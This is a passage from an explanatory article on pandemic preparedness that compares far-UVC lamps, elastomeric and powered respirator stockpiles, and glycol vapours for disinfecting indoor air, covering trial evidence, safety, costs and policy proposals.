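For a buyer who follows ICNIRP, the 92% reduction at the medium setting is the more relevant result. The peak dose at that setting slightly exceeded ICNIRP's limit of 23 mJ/cm², but only someone standing directly under a lamp all day would receive it. Eadie and colleagues point out that the limit applies to the dose a person receives while moving around, so the lamps could have been about five times as bright. Many installers still apply the limit to the peak dose because doing so is simpler and safer.

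Studies in animals and human volunteers have found little or no harm to skin or eyes from filtered far-UVC. Most have been short, and they provide little evidence about decades of exposure or about people unusually sensitive to light. Eyes are especially hard to study outside a living body, because tears and blinking affect the dose. In late 2023 Founders Pledge estimated a roughly 15% chance that researchers would uncover health risks serious enough to prevent or halt widespread use of far-UVC in occupied rooms.

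### Ozone and particles

Far-UVC from krypton chloride lamps also turns some of the oxygen in the air into ozone, which irritates the lungs. Conventional 254-nanometre lamps typically produce no ozone. In *Effects of germicidal far-UVC on ozone and particulate matter*, Hosseini Narouei, Tang and colleagues (2025) describe how this ozone leads to the formation of fine organic particles. Ozone and particles build up most in poorly ventilated rooms, which are also the rooms that gain most from the lamps.

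Buonanno and colleagues found no effect on ozone or particles, but they did not expect one in a room with 36 air changes an hour. The chemist Jose-Luis Jimenez, who co-wrote a study of these reactions, suggested in 2022 that deaths from the particles might be of similar magnitude to the Covid-19 deaths that the lamps prevented. The study was more cautious and stated that the low concentrations would not necessarily do significant harm. Jimenez also included only Covid-19 and influenza in his comparison, and assumed that deaths would fall in proportion to the number of rooms with lamps. Ventilation and using no more light than a room needs both reduce the problem.

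### What the Blueprint concluded

According to Blueprint's summary of *Blueprint for Far-UVC*, kept by Longterm Wiki, the technology could be a significant advance in controlling airborne infection if researchers settle certain questions and someone writes guidelines for using it. The report lists how best to install the lamps among its research priorities, and it also covers damage to materials and ways of limiting ozone.

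Blueprint's staff are more confident that far-UVC is safe than that it is effective. *A Blueprint for Far-UVC Use in Sustainable Air Disinfection*, a conference abstract by Montavon, Swett and Williamson (2025), concludes that current evidence supports its safety below existing exposure guidelines. The argument that it would reduce infections relies on Wells–Riley modelling, which assumes that people are infected through the air in the room.

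Huang writes that, according to the report, preliminary analyses suggest far-UVC could be highly cost-effective in a range of settings. As a rough illustration, suppose a room has five lamps that cost $500 each, the price of the cheaper model, and last five years. Ignoring electricity and installation, the lamps cost $500 a year. If 25 people use the room and respiratory infections cost each of them $200 a year, the lamps would pay for themselves by preventing a tenth of those infections, though trials would need to show whether they do.

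### Trials that count infections

The best completed trial of ultraviolet light in care homes used conventional 254-nanometre appliances. Shoubridge, Brass and colleagues (2025), in *Germicidal UV Light and Incidence of Acute Respiratory Infection in Long-Term Care*, divided each of four homes in South Australia into two zones. The appliances ran in one zone for six weeks and stayed off in the other, and after a two-week break the zones swapped. The trial ran seven such cycles between August 2021 and November 2023.

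Residents had 248 respiratory infections in the control periods and 227 with the appliances on. The rate was 9% lower with the appliances on, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a 23% reduction to a 9% increase, so chance could easily explain the difference. The researchers had designed the trial to detect a halving of infections. A week-by-week comparison of running totals gave a statistically significant reduction of 12.2%. But the researchers chose that analysis after the fact, and a lucky stretch early on affects every later total, so the planned comparison deserves more weight.

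This is a weak test of far-UVC. The appliances cleaned only the air that passed through them, and the researchers put them in corridors, lobbies and dining rooms but not bedrooms. Staff and residents also knew when the appliances were running. Still, the result suggests that treating shared rooms alone will not halve infections in a care home.

Far-UVC results from Denmark look much better, and almost suspiciously good. In *The potential effectiveness of far-UVC (222 nm) in preventing infections*, Kristensen, Mogensen and colleagues (2026) compared ten care homes without lamps, one with lamps in its common rooms, and one with lamps in both common rooms and bedrooms. Over six months, they counted infections that led to hospital treatment. After adjustment for age, the rate was 88% lower in the home with lamps only in common rooms, but 31% lower in the home that also had them in bedrooms, a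 difference compatible with chance.

More light should not produce a smaller benefit. Each lamp group had only one home, so the study cannot separate the effect of the lamps from anything else unusual about that home. The home with the 88% reduction had younger residents and, unlike most of the others, cleaned its common rooms every day. The count included urinary infections, which often come from a patient's own bacteria and which clean air would not prevent. The paper also lists UV Medico, which makes the lamps, as an author affiliation. Kristensen and colleagues acknowledge most of these weaknesses and call for a randomised trial.

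One such trial has taken place in Nova Scotia. Nix, Meeker and colleagues (2024) published its protocol as *Preventing Respiratory Viral Illness Invisibly (PRiVII)*. According to a copy of its registry entry on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, which has the same title, three care homes with 550 residents were to randomly assign "neighbourhoods" of 18 to 36 people to far-UVC or matching placebo lamps in common areas, over two or three influenza seasons. Neither residents nor staff were to know which lamps they had. This design is much better than Denmark's, but roughly 15 to 30 neighbourhoods is few for a cluster-randomised trial, and residents spend only three or four hours a day in the treated areas. Staff who work in several neighbourhoods could also carry infections between them.

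The registry lists the trial as completed, though the Danish paper described it as ongoing in June 2026. No results seem to have appeared, which leaves far-UVC without a published randomised trial showing whether it prevents infections.

Other trials will provide some of the missing evidence. *Efficacy of ultraviolet germicidal irradiation (UVGI) devices* (Cornille, Luneau and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised crossover trial of germicidal ultraviolet devices in French nursing homes. PreMiEr's *International Trial to Test Far-UVC Light as a Hospital Disinfection Tool* (2026) describes a blinded trial of real and sham far-UVC lamps at sinks in two hospitals in La Paz, Bolivia. The Bolivian trial will measure drug-resistant bacteria on surfaces and in the air, so a good result would not show whether fewer patients fall ill.

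Blueprint's own programme for gathering infection data is Far-UVC for Infection Reduction (FIR). For an application to the programme, Nnadi planned to use nasal swabs as the main measure of success. Swabs can detect infections without symptoms and rely less on the judgement of staff who may know where the lamps are. No FIR awards or results seem to have become public by early December 2026.

### Ventilation, filters and ASHRAE 241

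The air changes from different methods add up, so standard 241 from ASHRAE, the US-based society of heating and ventilation engineers, sets targets for equivalent clean air. A building can meet them with outdoor air, filters, ultraviolet light or a mixture. Montavon argues that classrooms, gyms and restaurants would often need impractically high ventilation rates to reduce the risk enough, and that far-UVC could supply the rest of the equivalent clean air with less energy.

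A classroom of 200 cubic metres with 25 people needs nine air changes an hour to give each person 20 litres of clean air per second. If ventilation provides three, the room needs another six, or 1,200 cubic metres an hour. A portable filter delivers between 200 and 500 cubic metres an hour, according to Eadie and colleagues, so the room would need three to six of them, all with fans running. Far-UVC could silently provide the equivalent of six air changes at about a sixth of the ICNIRP limit, based on laboratory figures for coronavirus.

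Far-UVC cannot replace ventilation or filtration, however, because ventilation also removes carbon dioxide and ozone, and filters also catch smoke and pollen. A building designed to stay open in a pandemic would sensibly have all three, with far-UVC where crowding makes the other two too noisy or expensive.

A University of Bristol study, the largest real-world trial of portable air filters so far, found that they made no difference to respiratory infections among care home residents, according to AirQualityNews' *Air filters fail to reduce infections in care homes, trial finds*. Liz Szabo, in CIDRAP's *Can air purifiers prevent flu and COVID-19 in nursing homes?*, concludes that purifiers can help "only if they're used properly". Far-UVC lamps make no noise, so people have one less reason to switch them off, but Kristensen and colleagues still found a few of theirs unplugged.

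### Should donors favour one wavelength?

Founders Pledge recommends Blueprint, but in late 2023 it argued that donors should support germicidal ultraviolet of every wavelength. Conventional lamps are cheaper, have been used for decades and shine across the upper part of the room, away from people. An experiment recounted by Eadie and colleagues also suggests that they prevent infection. Among guinea pigs exposed to air from tuberculosis patients, 35% became infected without upper-room lamps and 9.5% with them. But these lamps need fairly high ceilings, skilled installers and enough air movement to carry germs up into the light. Founders Pledge also thought that speeding up far-UVC slightly was not worth risking a safety scare that could turn the public against all germicidal ultraviolet.

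A supporter of far-UVC at 1Day Sooner replied that research funding is a special case. Far-UVC has more unanswered questions than conventional lamps but may be easier to install, so studying it could do more to spread germicidal ultraviolet in general. The market is also too small to pay for the safety studies. The supporter agreed that anyone paying for installations should be neutral about wavelength. That division seems sensible, and it leaves little disagreement with Blueprint, which mostly funds research.

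Founders Pledge also cited an estimate that cleaning the air in US public buildings, including with germicidal ultraviolet, could cut transmission of respiratory viruses by 30 to 75%. A 75% cut would stop a virus with an R0 of 3, but a 30% cut would only lower its reproduction number to 2.1. The range depends heavily on which buildings count as public. One reader, taking the term narrowly, guessed that they account for less than a tenth of transmission. If so, even perfect lamps in all of them could not cut transmission by 30%.

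## Respirators and glycol vapours for an emergency

If a severe pandemic began next year, few buildings would have far-UVC lamps, and manufacturers could not equip the rest in time. Ordinary air filters could not cover the remaining buildings in time either. *Emergency deployment of in-room air filtration systems for pandemic resilience*, by ALLFED, a nonprofit that plans for global catastrophes, estimates that covering the world with emergency filters would take about five years, although North America and parts of Europe could come close within about one. Blueprint therefore also backs respirators and glycol vapours, which people could use much sooner because employers can store respirators beforehand and industry already makes glycols in bulk.

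### How a respirator protects

Germs reach the wearer of a respirator either through the filter or through gaps between the mask and the face. Suppose that a share L of the air a person inhales leaks in at the edge, and that the filter lets through a share p of the particles that reach it. The wearer then inhales this fraction of the germs in the surrounding air:

L + (1 − L)p

The protection factor is one divided by this fraction. A disposable N95 catches at least 95% of the particles that are hardest to filter, so p is at most 0.05. With a perfect seal, that gives a factor of 20. With a 10% leak, the factor falls to about 7. A filter that catches 99.97% of particles would raise it only to 10 if the leak stayed at 10%, but with a 1% leak the same filter gives a factor of about 97.

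A half-face elastomeric respirator covers the nose and mouth with soft rubber or silicone, and the wearer replaces only the filters. *The Major Role of Reusable Respirators in Increasing Respiratory Protection* (Walker, Straus and colleagues, 2024) summarises a meeting of hospitals, manufacturers and officials at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. An expert there attributed the advantage of elastomerics to smaller leaks around the sides, not to better filters.

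A powered air-purifying respirator (PAPR) uses a fan to push filtered air into a hood or mask. Air flows out through any gaps, so the wearer doesn't need a tight seal and can have a beard. *The Four Pillars*, the essay that sets out Snyder-Beattie's programme, gives rough figures for each type.

| Type | Daily cost over six months | Price of one | Protection factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgical mask | 5–10 cents | 5–10 cents | Under 10 |
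| Disposable N95 | 25–50 cents | 50 cents to $1 | 10–100 |
| Half-face elastomeric | 10–50 cents | $20–80 | 100–1,000 or more |
| Powered | $5–15 | $600–2,500 | About 10,000 |

US workplace rules are much more cautious. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) requires N95s and half-face elastomerics to reach a factor of 100 in a fit test, which checks the seal on each worker's face. But it assumes they achieve a factor of only 10 at work, because seals slip when people move and talk.

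Masks that also filter exhaled air protect other people. If two people each wear one with a protection factor of 100, the combined factor is 10,000 by the essay's calculation. A shop worker facing an unmasked customer would have a factor of 100 at best. Older elastomeric respirators did not filter exhaled air, but *Protecting U.S. Critical Infrastructure with Resilience Caches of Reusable Respirators*, a policy memo from the Federation of American Scientists, names newer models that do.

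### The PPE Blueprint

*Towards a Theory of Pandemic-Proof PPE* (2024) is Blueprint Biosecurity's plan for respirators. Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy that Deloitte has since acquired, wrote it with Blueprint. They wanted to establish what critical workers would need against a "feasible, worst-case pathogen", which earlier work had not properly described. They note that during Covid-19, stockpiles were too small, some products were counterfeit, and poor designs reduced protection and made people's jobs harder.

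The two organisations went through job categories one by one to count the people who keep society running and probably cannot work from home. They included everyone in farming and health care, but only about 40% of industrial, service and military workers. Mulhall, Ozbek and colleagues, in *Developing back-up plans to protect vital sectors in catastrophic pandemics*, calculate that this comes to about 45 million people in the United States. (Blueprint's Aman Patel is one of the paper's authors.)

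The PPE Blueprint's main finding about N95s is that they would not keep indoor workers safe if a pandemic virus were as contagious as measles and as deadly as the 1918 influenza. N95s might be enough for people who work outdoors or alone, but everyone else would need elastomerics, powered respirators or better designs that manufacturers have yet to develop.

According to Walker and colleagues, Gryphon recommended that governments stockpile enough respirators for 150 days. Of these, 90% would be elastomeric and 10% would be powered, for workers whom elastomerics do not suit. Gryphon's figure for the United States was 58 million elastomerics, including spares for loss and damage. That is about 1.3 for each of the 45 million workers.

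Mulhall and colleagues simulated the first three months of an extreme pandemic and estimated that US critical workers would need 29 million reusable respirators, with a 90% range from 11 to 64 million. National, military and hospital stockpiles together hold only about 860,000. Stock in warehouses, shops and private workplaces would raise the total to 6.6 million if it could be collected and redistributed.

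Much of the uncertainty is about who counts as critical. Mulhall and colleagues' low estimate is about 10 million people, which assumes that restaurants and shops close and food is delivered to homes. They also found that the workers needed to make and distribute more respirators would require about 270,000 respirators, which the national stockpile could probably supply if officials sent them to those workers first.

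### Comparing two stockpiles

Suppose the government wants to protect 45 million workers for 150 days, and each worker uses one N95 a day. The prices, shelf lives and storage figures below come from the Federation of American Scientists, which drew partly on the PPE Blueprint.

| | Disposable N95s | Elastomeric respirators |
|---|---|---|
| Masks per worker | 150 | 1.3 |
| Total | 6.75 billion | 58 million |
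| Price each | About $1 | $20–40 |
| First purchase | $6.75 billion | $1.2–2.3 billion |
| Shelf life | 5 years | 10 years, but 5 for filters |
| Storage space (N95s = 100) | 100 | 1.5 |

Over ten years, the government would have to buy the N95s twice, while the elastomerics would need only new filters. The result depends on assuming that each person uses one N95 a day. The first purchase would cost the same either way if each N95 lasted between three and six days, with the exact number depending on the price of the elastomerics. Reusing N95s often loosens the seal, so this saving would reduce protection somewhat.

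Walker and colleagues quote overlapping cost ranges of $62.50 to $392.50 per person per year in a pandemic for N95s and $30 to $180 for elastomerics. The difference in storage space is clearer. In 2022 the Strategic National Stockpile, the federal reserve of emergency medical supplies, held about 540 million N95s, enough to give 50 million workers one a day for less than 11 days.

### Reserves at the workplace

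In its memo to the administration that would take office in 2025, the Federation of American Scientists proposed that operators of critical infrastructure who receive federal emergency-preparedness money should keep at least one reusable respirator for each critical worker. OSHA could extend the rule to other employers. The operators could store the masks on site, pay a distributor to keep them in rotation, or buy an option on a manufacturer's future output. The last choice would leave workers exposed until their masks arrived.

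The memo estimates that the reserve would cost about $3 per worker a year, while an infected employee costs an employer $340 a day. The $3 figure equals the price of a $30 mask spread over ten years, so it seems to leave out replacement filters. The reserve would still be cheap at several times that price. Victoria Slaughter, Blueprint's director for PPE, also advises employers to keep reserves, because shortages and price spikes are likely to recur.

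No federal requirement for such caches appears to be in force as of late 2026. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Reusable Respirators to Protect Workers at Risk During Emergencies* (2025) was still arguing that the national stockpile needed reusable models. The Center had earlier recommended a first purchase of only 200,000 respirators, 0.3% of Gryphon's 58 million, for about $10 million. Lack of money is a large part of the problem. The stockpile traditionally holds products with no commercial alternative, such as certain vaccines, and it bought PPE with supplementary funds that have run out.

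Employers who hand out respirators usually have to arrange medical evaluations first, which could slow distribution in a crisis. Occupational Health & Safety's *Respiratory Protection* (2026) describes an OSHA proposal to drop the evaluations for N95s and loose-fitting powered respirators. The proposal leaves out elastomerics, the masks that Gryphon mainly recommends, so it would help the alternatives more.

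Stockpiled respirators also have to work when they are needed. The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), which certifies respirators, suggests taking 40 masks at random from each production lot and running three pass/fail tests, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *New NIOSH Bulletin Explains How to Sample and Test Stockpiled Respirators* (2026). If 5% of a large lot were faulty, a sample of 40 would include at least one bad mask 87% of the time. CDC's *Tips for Managing Personal Protective Equipment in Your Stockpile* stresses knowing which models employees were fit-tested on, since a mask that seals well on one face may leak on another.

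### How much protection is enough?

Kevin Esvelt and colleagues think that even elastomerics would fall short. Their *Securing Civilisation Against Catastrophic Pandemics* (2023), written for the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), describes a "Wildfire" pandemic with an R0 above 5.5 that kills more than a fifth of the people it infects. According to the GCSP summary, N95s will "reliably fail" against such threats. Esvelt's group adds that most people would not get even tenfold protection from an elastomeric, because nobody could fit-test millions of workers in an emergency.

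The goal is "pandemic-proof" equipment that removes more than 99.97% of infectious particles, fits more than 90% of people without testing or training, stays comfortable all day for months and costs about $200. Powered respirators come closest, but they are expensive, noisy and often uncomfortable.

The table shows a full-time worker's chance of catching the disease at work over 150 days, or roughly 100 shifts, calculated with the Wells–Riley model from the discussion of far-UVC. It covers workers who, without a mask, would inhale either 0.05 infectious doses or one dose per shift.

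| Protection factor | 0.05 doses per shift | 1 dose per shift |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no mask) | 99% | Nearly 100% |
| 10 | 39% | Nearly 100% |
| 100 | 5% | 63% |
| 10,000 | 0.05% | 1% |

At the lower exposure, a well-fitted elastomeric respirator prevents most infections. At the higher exposure, only a powered respirator or good masks on both people would be enough. The disagreement is therefore partly about how contaminated the air would be, and partly about whether elastomerics on untrained workers would achieve a protection factor closer to 10 or to 100. Ventilation and far-UVC could make the air cleaner. Walker and colleagues report that elastomerics pass a first fit test more often than N95s and keep their fit better, but participants at the meeting expected more trouble outside hospitals. One suggestion was an "imperfect use index", like the figures for contraceptives, showing how well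 each mask works when worn carelessly.

Price and supply favour Blueprint's position. The Latecomer's *Essential Workers Need Essential Protection*, which Esvelt wrote with Ben Mueller and Vaishnav Sunil, puts powered respirators at $1,000 to $1,800 each and global sales at about 2 million a year. Equipping 45 million workers would cost $45–81 billion and take more than 22 years of current sales. Equipping 10 million, the low end of Mulhall and colleagues' estimate, would cost $10–18 billion and take five years of sales. Esvelt and colleagues answer that government orders would lower prices, and mention a startup that claims to have made a powered model for $300 but lacked the demand to sell it.

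Even in Gryphon's mixed stockpile, giving powered respirators to a tenth of 45 million workers would cost $4.5–8.1 billion at those prices, more than the elastomerics for everyone else. For a stockpile that has to be ready within a few years, elastomerics still look like the better purchase. Powered models make sense for the most exposed jobs and for people who cannot wear a tight mask. Esvelt's case would be much stronger if a $300 version reached the market.

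### Comfort and the willingness to work

Workers also have to trust their masks enough to come to work. During the West African Ebola outbreak of 2014–2016, Liberia's rice yields fell by 12% nationally and by up to 25% in the worst-hit districts. Mulhall and colleagues attribute this largely to fear of infection, since relatively few people caught the disease. Esvelt's group expects stories of workers infecting their families to circulate however good the equipment is. They want campaigns to start well before a pandemic, ideally with trusted community leaders and public figures, to build confidence in what scientific experts say about a threat.

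Evidence on comfort is mixed. In a 2016 survey of 1,152 health workers, respondents preferred elastomerics to N95s for high-risk work. In a larger survey in 2021, about half preferred elastomerics or powered respirators, and the most common complaint about elastomerics was that they made it hard to communicate. But Esvelt's group cites research in which more than 90% of people who wore tight masks for long periods had headaches or skin reactions. Many people would tolerate discomfort in a deadly pandemic, but perhaps not for 150 days.

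Hospital workers also have trainers and fit-testers nearby, unlike most farm workers. At a bird flu workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Personal Protective Equipment for Influenza A(H5N1) in High-Risk Farm Settings* (2026), the engineer Herek Clack warned about voluntary schemes that rely on farm workers to wear respirators they dislike, with no formal programme to check the fit. Reusable respirators also need cleaning, and research presented at the Johns Hopkins meeting found that workers did this inadequately when left to themselves. Hospitals can collect and disinfect respirators centrally, as fire services do with shared equipment, but a small water utility would have to set up such a system from scratch.

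If masks ran short, the Johns Hopkins team would give them first to frontline hospital staff. Esvelt's group would start with workers in food, water, power and law enforcement, arguing that most people would survive without hospitals but not without food or water. They concede that losing medical care might discourage other workers from taking risks. Some jobs, such as repairing cables alone, need no mask, so changing how people work could stretch the supply.

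### How glycol vapours work

Workers have to take their respirators off to eat and sleep, and glycol vapours might make the air safer where they do so. Glycols are alcohols used in cosmetics, food and theatrical fog. Vox's *The old tech that could help stop the next airborne pandemic* reports that propylene, dipropylene and triethylene glycol can inactivate germs at concentrations too low to see, smell or taste.

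Nobody knows exactly how glycol vapours inactivate germs. The usual explanation is that airborne droplets absorb the vapour until the germs inside are in a concentrated glycol solution, which may damage their proteins and fatty outer membranes. That would fit the view of Curtis Donskey, an infectious disease physician quoted by Vox, that glycols work especially well against viruses with such a membrane, including influenza and the Covid-19 virus.

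A simple calculation shows why so little vapour might be enough, and why humidity matters. Let g be the amount of triethylene glycol in the air as a share of the most that air can hold, and h the relative humidity. If the droplet behaves as an ideal mixture, it absorbs glycol and water molecules in the ratio g to h. A glycol molecule weighs about 8.3 times as much as a water molecule, so the ratio by weight is

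8.3 × g/h

At 50% humidity and with g at 20%, a droplet ends up with about 3.3 times as much glycol as water by weight. At 80% humidity the ratio falls to about 2.1, and any additional glycol would start to condense into visible fog. Very dry air may also be a problem, because a dried-out droplet probably absorbs vapour more slowly. Salts and proteins in real droplets complicate the calculation, so experiments are needed to find the right dose.

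### The evidence from a children's hospital and from test chambers

The most striking result comes from a children's hospital where researchers treated some wards with glycol vapour over three winters between 1941 and 1944. Vox reports that the treated wards had 96% fewer colds than the untreated ones, and 90% fewer bronchial, throat and middle-ear infections combined. No far-UVC trial of comparable design has found nearly as large a reduction.

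The result deserves caution because colds spread within a ward, so a few chance events may explain the difference. Swett told Vox that research standards were different then, but the study "shows where the potential could be". Children in a ward also breathe treated air day and night, whereas office workers and pupils go home. Interest in the vapours faded after the 1940s as antibiotics became widely available, even though antibiotics don't work against viruses.

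In modern laboratory experiments, propylene glycol vapour has made influenza and the Covid-19 virus in airborne droplets non-infectious, at concentrations well below those that mammals tolerate. Other researchers have tested triethylene glycol on MS2, a virus that infects bacteria and is harmless to people. MS2 has no fatty membrane, so if Donskey is right, it should be harder to inactivate than influenza.

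The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has found that the measured effect of glycol vapour on airborne viruses depends on the test method. One possible reason is that the liquid carrying the virus affects how much glycol a droplet absorbs. Another is that glycol that enters the sampler with the virus could keep working after the test ends. A single percentage from one test chamber is therefore a poor guide to how well glycol would work in a classroom.

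### Safety, approval and supply

The three glycols seem safe to breathe at low concentrations. In an interview for Rutgers' *A Chemical That Kills Viruses Could Have Saved Lives During Pandemic*, the researcher Goldman points out that nearly everyone has been exposed to triethylene glycol through air fresheners and stage fog without apparent harm. This is reassuring about occasional exposure, but it does not show whether children or people with asthma could safely breathe the vapour for eight hours a day over many months.

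In the United States, companies generally need EPA approval to sell a chemical with the claim that it kills airborne germs. In 2021 the agency gave Georgia and Tennessee temporary emergency permission to use a triethylene glycol product in some indoor spaces. Goldman and colleagues have since argued for approving the chemical as an antiviral. The Canadian Science Policy Centre's *Building Pandemic Resilience Through Chemical Vapour Air Sanitizers*, an opinion piece, identifies the lack of clear rules and exposure limits for continuous use as the main barrier.

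Cost is unlikely to be an obstacle. Vox puts triethylene glycol at 10 to 50 cents a day for a room of 1,000 square feet (about 93 square metres), or $15 to $75 for 150 days. *The Four Pillars* adds that the United States already makes enough of it each year, mostly for processing natural gas, to treat all its industrial floorspace continuously and some of its homes. Governments would still need to divert that supply, find or build enough vaporisers and teach people to set the dose.

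BlueDot Impact's *Systematically de-risk glycol vapors for blocking indoor airborne transmission* estimates that a focused team could answer the main questions about safety, effectiveness and deployment in 18 to 24 months, for a few million dollars. Large trials that count infections might well cost more, but they should be easier to blind than trials of noisy air filters, because nobody in the room could tell whether the vaporiser contained glycol or water.
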